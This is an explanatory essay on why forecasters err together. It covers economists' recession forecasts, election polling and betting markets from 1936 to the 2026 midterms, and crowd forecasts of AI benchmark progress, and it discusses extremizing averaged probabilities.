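The simplest explanation is that economists all lack the same information. They rely on the same official statistics, which appear late, and on models in which the economy tends to return to its normal path. An and colleagues point out that the missed booms fit this explanation. So does the correlation of above 0.9 between the errors in private forecasts and those in the International Monetary Fund's forecasts. Financial crises do not seem to explain why recessions are hard to foresee, because the record was much the same when the researchers left out recessions that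 followed a currency or debt crisis.

Economists may also be slow to act on the news they have. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test based on the idea that forecasters who use all available information will revise their forecasts unpredictably. If one revision makes another in the same direction likely, they should have made the whole change at once. His explanation for gradual revisions was that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". An and colleagues found that when forecasters changed a growth forecast by one point between October and the following April, they changed it by another 0.35 points in the same direction, on average, by the next October.

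The run of upward revisions to inflation forecasts in 2021 also looks like slow updating. In recession years, however, An and colleagues found no statistically significant link between successive revisions, so slow updating may not explain the worst misses. A panel's average can also move slowly even if none of its members is stubborn. If each economist receives slightly different and unreliable news, each will sensibly react only in part, and the average will lag behind the forecast that their combined information would support.

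A third possible cause is that disagreeing with colleagues can hurt a forecaster's career. In a formal model that the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 1990, employers can't directly observe a manager's ability, so a manager who is wrong along with everyone else loses less reputation than one who is wrong alone. A forecaster who privately doubts the consensus likewise has a reason to stay near it. Wrongly predicting a recession might be especially damaging, which would fit the table of recessions, where missed recessions far outnumber false alarms.

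An and colleagues think the evidence favours a lack of information over a lack of incentives, because economists also miss booms, which a special fear of predicting recessions would not explain. Their argument is weaker against a general wish to stay near the consensus, which would make economists miss both. That wish is also consistent with 2023, when economists were willing to forecast a recession that many of their colleagues were also forecasting.

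The Philadelphia survey offers a partial check on the reputational motive, because the bank publishes individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names. Forecasters have little reputation to protect there, yet their errors for growth still correlate at 0.8 or more. This suggests that most of the correlation comes from what the economists all failed to foresee. But it doesn't rule out the reputational motive, since a bank's chief economist may well send the survey the same forecast they give clients under their own name.

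## The votes of 2016: polls, betting markets and forecasters wrong in the same direction

Economists err together partly because they read the same official statistics. Election forecasters depend even more heavily on one kind of evidence, the opinion poll. The best-known polling failure came in 1936, and researchers still dispute the usual account of it.

### Ten million ballots

Before the American presidential election of 1936, the magazine Literary Digest mailed mock ballots to 10 million people. It took their names from telephone directories, car registrations and magazine subscription lists, and 2.4 million replied, according to Kenyon College's *Great (and disastrous) moments in polling*. The returned ballots gave 55 percent to the Republican challenger, Alfred Landon, and 41 percent to President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 60.8 percent of the vote and 46 of the 48 states. Random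 Services' *The Literary Digest Poll* reports that the magazine had named the right winner in the previous four elections by similar methods, and that it closed two years after the 1936 election.

In a random sample of 2.4 million people, chance would move a percentage by only about 0.03 points. The Digest's figure for Roosevelt was about 20 points too low, so nearly all of the error was bias.

*President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes the magazine's wrong prediction mainly to non-response bias, because Landon's supporters returned their ballots and most of Roosevelt's did not. The mailing list, which is usually blamed, also favoured Landon, since many of Roosevelt's poorer supporters had no telephone or car and so never received a ballot. But the paper argues that the list alone would still have led the magazine to the right winner. Much of the evidence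 comes from a 1937 Gallup survey that asked people whether they had received a Digest ballot and whether they had returned it. Most of those who had received one had voted for Roosevelt, though by a smaller majority than the country as a whole.

The magazine could have corrected part of this error, because its ballot also asked how people had voted in 1932. About 51 percent of those who replied said they had voted Republican that year, compared with 40 percent of actual voters, according to a calculation in the online statistics textbook Runestone Academy. A statistician can allow for this by weighting the replies, counting each former Republican voter as a little under 0.8 of a person and each former Democrat as about 1.2. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, found that weighting by past vote would have made Roosevelt the projected winner, although his share would still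 have been far too low.

George Gallup, who had recently founded his own polling organisation, announced months before the election what the Digest would report. He had mailed postcards to about 3,000 people from lists like the magazine's, and his prediction was right to within about a point.

A poll asks people how they intend to vote, not who they think will win, so the Landon supporters who returned their ballots had not misjudged anything. Polls matter for the wisdom of crowds because forecasters and bettors base their guesses about the winner on them. A bias in the polls therefore becomes a bias shared by everyone who relies on them.

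### How large the shared error usually is

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, measured this bias by comparing 4,221 polls with the election results. The polls came from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The researchers' model separates the error shared by all polls of a race from the noise in each poll.

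A typical poll was off by about 3.5 percentage points in a candidate's share of the vote, about twice the error implied by the stated margin. The usual margin for a poll of 800 people is about 3.5 points either way, and that range is supposed to include the truth 95 times in 100. Based on the actual errors, the margin should have been about 7 points.

Polls of the same race shared an error that averaged about 2 points in size, sometimes favouring one party and sometimes the other. If these shared errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 2.5 points. The squared shared error is then about half of the squared total error (6.25 out of 12.25), so averaging any number of polls would lower the typical error only from 3.5 points to about 2.5. An error of 2.5 points in one candidate's share changes the gap between two candidates by about 5 points.

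Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters err together because they struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules for deciding who is likely to vote. Some of the measured error may also come from voters switching sides after answering a poll. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) warn in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* that estimates of this kind are very sensitive to the time between the poll and the vote.

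### Brexit

On 23 June 2016, Britain voted on whether to leave the European Union. Averages of the last polls put Remain ahead by two to four points, though a few individual polls had Leave slightly ahead. Betting odds on the day implied that Remain had more than an 80 percent chance of winning. When the Political Studies Association surveyed academics, journalists and pollsters a month earlier, 87 percent thought Remain was more likely to win.

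Leave won the Brexit referendum by 51.9 percent to 48.1. The poll averages missed the margin by six to eight points, which is large but not extraordinary compared with past errors in American polls.

The bettors made a different mistake by being more confident than the polls justified. If the error in a poll average's lead has a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the American state races, a side leading by two points wins about 66 percent of the time, and a side leading by four wins about 79 percent. British referendums may differ from American state elections, but one-off votes with no earlier result to weight by are probably harder to poll, which would push these percentages closer to 50.

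Bookmakers reported afterwards that most of the individual bets had been on Leave, but most of the money had been on Remain. Because betting odds follow the money, they favoured Remain. Counting each bettor once would have given the correct result, though possibly only because people who wanted to leave were keener to bet.

### One set of polls, five forecasts

In November 2016, the last national polls had Hillary Clinton ahead of Donald Trump by three to four points. She won the national vote by 2.1 points, so those polls were fairly accurate. But each state chooses its own electors, and polling averages had Clinton ahead by about six points in Wisconsin, three in Michigan and two in Pennsylvania. Trump won all three states by less than one point each, and by under 80,000 votes combined.

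On the last day, betting markets gave Trump a chance of winning between about 10 and 20 percent. The statistical forecasters disagreed far more, although they worked from much the same public polls. The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave Trump about 1 percent, the Huffington Post 2 percent, the New York Times 15 percent, and Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight 29 percent.

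The main reason was how they expected polling errors in different states to be related. Suppose a candidate has an 80 percent chance of winning each of five states and loses the election only by losing all five. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 percent. If all five states share the same error, a candidate who loses one loses them all, and the chance is 20 percent. The table adds two cases in between, which assume that errors follow a bell curve.

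| Correlation between the states' errors | Chance of losing all five | Chance of winning all five, if fully independent or fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | |
| 0.8 | 7% | |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

In every row, the candidate has the same polls and loses one state on average. The rows differ only in how strongly they assume polling errors are correlated across states, and this changes the chance of disaster by a factor of more than 600.

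There was good reason to assume that polling errors were highly correlated across states, because the same companies poll many states with the same methods, and a group that they fail to reach in Wisconsin probably lives in Michigan too. In 2016 many state pollsters did not weight their samples by education. Graduates are more likely to answer surveys, and they favoured Clinton, so these polls tended to overstate her support. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) found that the polls were more biased in 2016 than in earlier presidential elections, and that the unusually large number of undecided voters accounts for a sizeable part of the increase.

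The third column gives a rough estimate of how much error in Clinton's lead each forecast allowed for. It assumes that the election came down to one state where she led by three points, and shows the standard deviation of the error that would produce each forecast.

| Forecaster | Trump's chance | Typical error in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 1.3 points |
| Huffington Post | 2% | 1.5 points |
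| New York Times | 15% | 2.9 points |
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 5.4 points |

These numbers are not the actual inputs to the models, which simulated every state, but they can still be compared with the record up to 2014, when the typical error in a state lead was about 5 points. A forecaster would have given Trump a 27 percent chance by treating all of that error as common to the close states, or 12 percent by treating half of it as common and letting the rest cancel from state to state. It is hard to derive a 1 percent chance from that record. Wang wrote afterwards that he had badly underestimated the correlated error.

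One election cannot prove a probability right or wrong, but it can be evidence for one forecast over another. Trump's win was 29 times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's forecast as on Princeton's, which is strong evidence against Princeton's. The win is much weaker evidence that 29 percent was a better forecast than 15 percent.

### 2020, 2022 and 2024

Many pollsters began weighting by education after 2016, but the 2020 polls were less accurate. They overestimated Democratic candidates by an average of 4.7 points, compared with three points in 2016, according to Washington Post figures in Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026). Few people remember 2020 as a polling failure, because Joe Biden's lead was large enough that he won anyway.

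In 2024 the polls overestimated Democrats again, by 2.9 points. The best-known forecasting models gave Trump and Kamala Harris nearly equal chances of winning the presidency and showed them nearly level in seven decisive states. Trump won all seven. Silver had pointed out before the vote that a clean sweep by one candidate was more likely than any particular split, for the reason shown in the five-state example.

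Betting markets had a high reputation after the 2024 election. Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, gave Trump about 60 percent on the eve of the vote. His win is thin evidence that bettors knew more than the models, because it was only 1.2 times as likely under a 60 percent forecast as under a 50 percent one. Very few people also accounted for part of the price. A French trader staked more than $30 million on Trump and told the Wall Street Journal that he had commissioned private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote. His method worked in this case, and it resembles the questions that Prelec and colleagues put to their crowds.

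The markets had done badly in 2022. Bettors gave the Republicans about a 70 percent chance of taking the Senate, against just under 60 percent in FiveThirtyEight's model, and the Democrats kept it. The polls that year had a systematic error of less than one point. Bettors had also given Trump better odds than the models did in 2020. They leaned towards the Republicans in three elections running, which looks more like a habit than an ability to tell which way the polls are wrong, and the lean clearly helped them only once.

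### November 2026

Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) recounts that before the 2026 midterm elections, people who followed American politics wondered whether the polls were right or would underestimate the Republicans again, but the polls underestimated the Democrats.

The final polls had Democrats ahead by about nine points in the national vote for the House of Representatives. As of the 12 November count, they led by 56.1 percent to 42.4 (King, 2026, *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*). The polls typically pointed to about 235 Democratic seats out of 435. By early December the party had 260, with two races still open, which was the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*).

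Morris (2026), who runs his own poll, calculated that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points across the national vote and individual races. The typical miss since 1998 is 2.8 points, and this one ranks fourth in his data, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Kellner (2026), in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, calls the miss the largest this century, but he looks only at the national vote, where it was about five points.

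Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined. If the polls in each race had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the other races, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one election in 230. Some of the misses were very large. The table uses Stevenson's (2026) comparison from *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, made the day after the vote, while officials were still counting.

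| Race | Final polling average | Early count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat +2.6 | Democrat +12.1 | 9.5 points |
| Texas, governor | Republican +2.3 | Democrat +7.1 | 9.4 points |
| Georgia, Senate | Democrat +8.6 | Democrat +18.0 | 9.4 points |
| North Carolina, Senate | Democrat +11.0 | Democrat +19.6 | 8.6 points |
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican +2.6 | Democrat +4.4 | 7.0 points |
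| Iowa, Senate | tied | Democrat +4.1 | 4.1 points |

The betting markets got the overall result right. The Democrats won both the House, where Polymarket gave them a 94.5 percent chance, and the Senate, where it gave them 76 percent. The odds on its rival Kalshi were nearly the same. Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) reported that South Carolina was the markets' first conspicuous miss. The polling average there also had the wrong candidate ahead.

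Analysts disagree about why the polls were wrong. Morris blames pollsters' models of who is likely to vote, especially those that rely on past voting. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, but his final published figure was 12. Kellner blames the samples. In polls that published a breakdown by age, Democrats led by about 20 points among people under 30, but a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters put the lead at 41. He finds a similar but smaller gap among black and Asian voters, and notes that the polls were least accurate in Texas and the Carolinas, which have large minority populations.

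The two accounts may both be true, because Morris's best evidence comes from his own poll and Kellner is describing the average. Morris acknowledges a gap in his test. It checks whether a sample contains the right proportions of people who voted for Trump and Harris in 2024, so it would miss a shortage of Trump voters who had since changed sides. Weighting by past vote, which would have rescued the Literary Digest's forecast, has the same limit because it adjusts only for how people voted before.

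### Could anyone have known the direction?

The record since 2016 seems at first to offer an easy correction.

| Election | Average systematic error | Party the polls favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 points | Democrats |
| 2018 | under 1 point | |
| 2020 | 4.7 points | Democrats |
| 2022 | under 1 point | |
| 2024 | 2.9 points | Democrats |
| 2026 | 3.5 points | Republicans |

Subtracting three points from the Democrats' polling lead to correct for the 2016 error would have improved the forecasts of 2020 and 2024 but worsened those of 2018 and 2022. In 2026 it would have cut a nine-point lead to six when the actual lead was about fourteen. In hindsight, the polls underestimate Republicans when Trump himself is on the ballot. That rule rests on three elections and can't be tested on a fourth, because the Constitution bars him from being elected president again.

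Pollsters change their methods after each failure, so the bias that an analyst has just measured may no longer exist. Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026) quotes the analyst Sean Trende, who nine days before the vote could think of reasons for an error in either direction. One was that pollsters had overcorrected for 2016, 2020 and 2024. Another was that they gave too much weight to the turnout of 2024, which is close to what Morris concluded afterwards.

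Other clues from before the vote were mixed. The Democratic Strategist's *How Did Political Polls Do in 2025?* (2025) quotes an analysis that found the polls had underestimated Democrats in New Jersey and Virginia that year but overstated the lead of Zohran Mamdani, the Democrat who became mayor of New York. In September 2026 Morris had written that the polls might be underestimating Democrats. He was right, but his reason was partly mistaken, so others could not have relied on his forecast. He had suspected the way pollsters weighted their samples by politics, and after the election he found that the better samples were politically representative and the turnout models were at fault.

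The size of the error is far more predictable than its direction. In the Washington Post figures, polls favoured one party or the other by an average of two points over 14 election cycles. Forecasters can't know which way to move the estimate, but they can widen the range around it, and those who did so in 2016 made better forecasts.

### The case for averages and markets

Still, it is hard to name a better forecast than an average of polls. The average is usually more accurate than one poll chosen in advance, and the people who beat it in one year are, as with economists, hard to identify beforehand. Kellner recalls that two Democratic insiders assured him of a big win weeks before the 2026 vote, and that he feared partisan passion was clouding their judgement. They were right, but his caution was reasonable because insiders in both parties predict victory in most years.

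There is also respectable evidence for markets, though it is disputed. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls from five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market price was closer to the result 74 percent of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that the comparison is unfair, because a June poll measures opinion in June, whereas a June price forecasts the November result. Once they adjusted the polls for the way early leads usually shrink, the polls did better than the market.

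Markets and forecasters were again close in 2026. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, graded the last-day forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. For control of the Senate, Silver's model scored 0.032, Morris's own 0.043, Polymarket 0.056 and Kalshi 0.060, while three other models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. The Economist's model had put the odds for the Senate at about even. Someone who trusted either market would have done a little worse than with the two best models and much better than with the three worst, without having to know in advance which models were better.

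Morris, who was grading his own model, also reports that it was ahead of Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from August to the election. Those days are hardly separate tests, because one wave decided them all and favoured whichever forecaster had been most optimistic about the Democrats throughout. If the polls had erred the other way, Kalshi might have been ahead on all 95 days.

A list of upsets is weak evidence against prediction markets without a count of the favourites who won. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) cites upsets in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, where the favourites had stood as high as 90 percent, but if a 90 percent price is accurate, one in ten such favourites should lose. Overall accuracy rates can mislead too. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) quotes an unnamed person's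 figure of about 98 percent accuracy for Polymarket's election forecasts, but most American races are never in doubt, and anybody could call those correctly.

A betting market is also a poor check on the polls, because bettors read the polls. Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, used market prices in September to check whether the polls were exaggerating the Democrats' lead, and found that bettors broadly agreed with the polls. Their agreement shows that they knew of no strong reason to doubt the polls, which is somewhat useful, but it adds little independent evidence about the voters.

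A polling average is therefore best used as a central estimate, without trusting its precision. In the Texas Senate race of 2026, the Democrat had a polling lead of 2.6 points. With a typical error of 5 points in the lead, the 95 percent range would have run from about 7 points behind to nearly 13 ahead. The Democrat's early margin of 12.1 points falls just inside that range. The range was too wide to predict a winner, which was appropriate for such a small lead.

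## Forecasts of AI progress: a skilled crowd that erred on the low side

Election forecasters can check their methods against decades of results, but most of the record for forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from a handful of contests since 2019. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes from part of that record that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade." In the scored contests, crowds tended to underestimate how well AI systems would do on tests, but their errors on other measures of progress went both ways.

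### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 people 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some questions would be settled within about two years, while others looked ahead to 2100. About half the participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts.

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, picked the most accurate 2 percent each year and put them into teams the next year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most superforecasters earned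 the title this way and the rest on a public forecasting website. They have shown their skill mainly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, found little evidence that it extends to technical fields such as AI.

The experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or risks to human survival in general. Few were AI specialists. Only five of these specialists forecast whether artificial general intelligence would exist by certain dates, and nine forecast when an advanced AI system would arrive. The expert group was also an unusual sample of its professions. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quote the institute's report as stating that 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of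 the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Participants made individual forecasts and refined them in teams over four stages, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. The institute then took the median of the individual forecasts in each group. Participants had read one another's arguments, so their errors were not independent. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38 percent, while the AI specialists' rose by 35 percent. As in Zurich, the superforecasters' narrower spread is not evidence of accuracy. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

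### Four results that few expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Another was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to each actual outcome.

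| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, the figure is presumably the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the best system's. If a group's forecasts have no bias, these figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent over many questions and average about 50. Both groups averaged well below 50, and the superforecasters were much further below it.

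Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters did worse on AI but made up for it on other questions, partly because both groups overestimated climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

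The experts therefore expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their errors smaller for AI but larger for hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who concluded from the AI results alone that forecasters underestimate new technology, and raised the climate forecasts to correct for it, would have made them less accurate.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did not even beat a rule that assumed no change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

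### A contest that turned on one day

Before the tournament, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest that is now the most quoted evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

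Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest opened. The crowd expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, the crowd expected 57.1 percent and the result was 68 percent. Both results were in the far tail of the crowd's forecasts. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected in recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower in making image recognition resistant to deliberately misleading pictures.

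The MATH result came from a model called Minerva, and its makers published it on the day the question closed. Before that, the record was about 7 percent. If they had published a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high, and the best-known example of underestimated AI progress would have been an overestimate for that year.

The timing only partly excuses the crowd, which gave almost no chance to a jump that was about to happen. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

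Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in 2022, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with those of other forecasters. The MATH score of 69.6 percent fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that gathers predictions from the public, did slightly better. The Hypermind crowd again missed MMLU by a wide margin. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself highest, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind.

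*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests using such records to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. This ranking is a weak basis for doing so because it covers only two benchmarks. Steinhardt also had to judge the tournament's participants indirectly, by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus forecasts made in 2023. The institute's later scoring confirmed, though, that the experts were closer than the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

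### Where crowds were right or expected too much

Results were more mixed on a larger set of questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

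Some of the overestimates may have little to do with AI. Prieto points out that one measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. A 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions found weak signs that the crowd expected AI to progress faster than it did.

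Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
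| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was also too low, by a much larger proportion. Public concern rose far less than the crowd expected.

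These 421 people were an unusual crowd. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts may therefore have been good as much because of who answered as because of averaging. Even so, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner.

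### Why the guesses leaned the same way

Several of the tournament teams' written reasons relied on past rates of change. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, quotes a team that thought costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for some years. On a related question about how quickly training becomes more efficient, the same team argued that fast improvement is hard to sustain and usually slows. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost about $60 million, which was already more than the superforecasters' median for 2024.

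Extending past trends is usually sensible, as the success of the trend rule on the 38 questions shows, but it works less well when there is little past data. In 2021, researchers had tested few systems on MATH, and the scores gave little indication of how fast they would rise. By the end of 2024, forecasters had years of benchmark results but only a short history of AI companies' revenue, which Epoch AI gives as one reason for the larger errors outside the benchmarks.

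Respondents also started from the same figures. The AI Digest told them that the three companies' revenue was running at $4.7 billion a year, but the OpenAI part of that figure was several months old. Epoch AI puts the true rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, at the high end of the growth rates many respondents used, would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion. Revenue in fact grew almost fivefold, so the stale figure explains only some of the shortfall.

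Shared reading affected forecasts in both directions. One tournament participant quoted Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress, and the superforecasters did raise their MATH forecasts between the first and final stages. But Hadshar also reports that teams argued for slower progress on the grounds that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Metaculus was the most accurate of the crowds that Steinhardt compared on the 2023 benchmarks. Forecasters who lowered its numbers were correcting for a bias that had reversed, like someone who took three points off the Democrats' lead in 2026.

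A few people had some of the information the crowd lacked, but they were bound to keep it secret. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament wrote that they had known the MMLU score of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, many months before the public did. They sat out the question for that reason. When economists miss a recession, by contrast, they lack a fact that nobody has yet.

### Why a few linked questions prove little

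The low probabilities are weaker evidence of a persistent bias than they appear, because the benchmarks are not fully separate tests of the forecasters. Better language models raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together. Epoch AI likewise found that scores on its five benchmarks were closely correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability.

The superforecasters' probabilities for the three benchmarks average about 12 percent. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, an average this low would occur in about one tournament in 120. If the three questions were effectively one question, it would occur in about one in eight. For the experts, whose probabilities average 30 percent, the corresponding chances are about one in eight and three in ten. The actual questions fall somewhere between these two cases, so the superforecasters' record is suggestive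 evidence of bias and the experts' is weak evidence.

This calculation leaves out the olympiad medal because that question asked for a year. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the question would still be open and could not be scored. Early scoring of questions about when something will happen therefore mostly covers events that came sooner than forecasters expected. Forecasts that were too early take longer to score.

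The contests also overlap. The misses in Steinhardt's first round were on MATH and MMLU, as were two of the three benchmark misses in the tournament. Treating each contest as independent evidence would count the same advance in language models several times.

### Making an average bolder

If a crowd's probabilities are wrong in a known way, a formula might correct them. The usual correction is extremizing, which pushes an averaged probability away from 50 percent. One common method converts the probability to odds and raises them to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a probability of 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1).

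Averaged probabilities tend to be too cautious, partly because of the drift towards 50 percent that Satopää and colleagues measured and partly because each person knows only some of the evidence. Suppose two people start with no idea whether an event will happen, and each then finds a different clue that makes it three times as likely to happen as not. Each says 75 percent, so their average is 75 percent. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds and say 90 percent, which is also the result of squaring the average's odds. But if both people had found the same clue, 75 percent would already be right, and squaring would produce an overconfident forecast. How far to extremize the average therefore depends on how much of the crowd's information is shared.

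The best evidence on extremizing comes from the IARPA tournament. The Good Judgment Project won it with averaged and extremized forecasts, but it also had better forecasters and organised them into teams, so the win does not isolate the effect of extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) summarises studies in which extremizing generally improved the average. Teams of superforecasters needed little or no extremizing, and people who rated themselves as more expert needed less. This fits the example with the clues, because members of such teams have already shared what they know. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which draws on the same tournament, explains why extremizing helps more often than it hurts but cannot guarantee a gain. Sometimes the right adjustment is towards 50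 percent, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremizing.

Prieto also found limited evidence, in an earlier set of 23 yes-or-no AI questions on Metaculus, that the forecasts were too close to 50%. The best estimate implies that squaring the odds would have been about right, though the margin of error just barely included no correction at all.

Squaring the odds is risky when the probability is low. A crowd forecast of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, which squaring turns into 1 to 81, or about 1.2 percent. If the event does not happen, the Brier score improves from 0.01 to almost 0, but if it does, the score worsens from 0.81 to 0.98. Squaring improves the average score only if events forecast at 10 percent happen less than about 5.6 percent of the time.

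In a small example from the 2025 survey, the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability of its models to act on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Squaring the odds would have changed the forecasts to 69, 78 and 16 percent. That would have improved the first two but worsened the third so much that the average Brier score would have risen from 0.26 to 0.29.

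Squaring the odds would have cut the 2022 superforecasters' estimated chance of an AI winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025 from 2.3 percent to 0.06 percent. Extremizing assumes that the crowd leans the right way but not far enough, whereas the superforecasters leaned the wrong way on the AI questions.

### Forecasts that are still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer forecasts from a standing panel surveyed in April and May 2026. One question concerned the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of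 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record can only rise, so both medians will be too low if it gains another half hour by the end of December.

The superforecasters are now less cautious than the experts on some questions. They expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expect it by 2030. Since the summer of 2025, both groups have raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by more.

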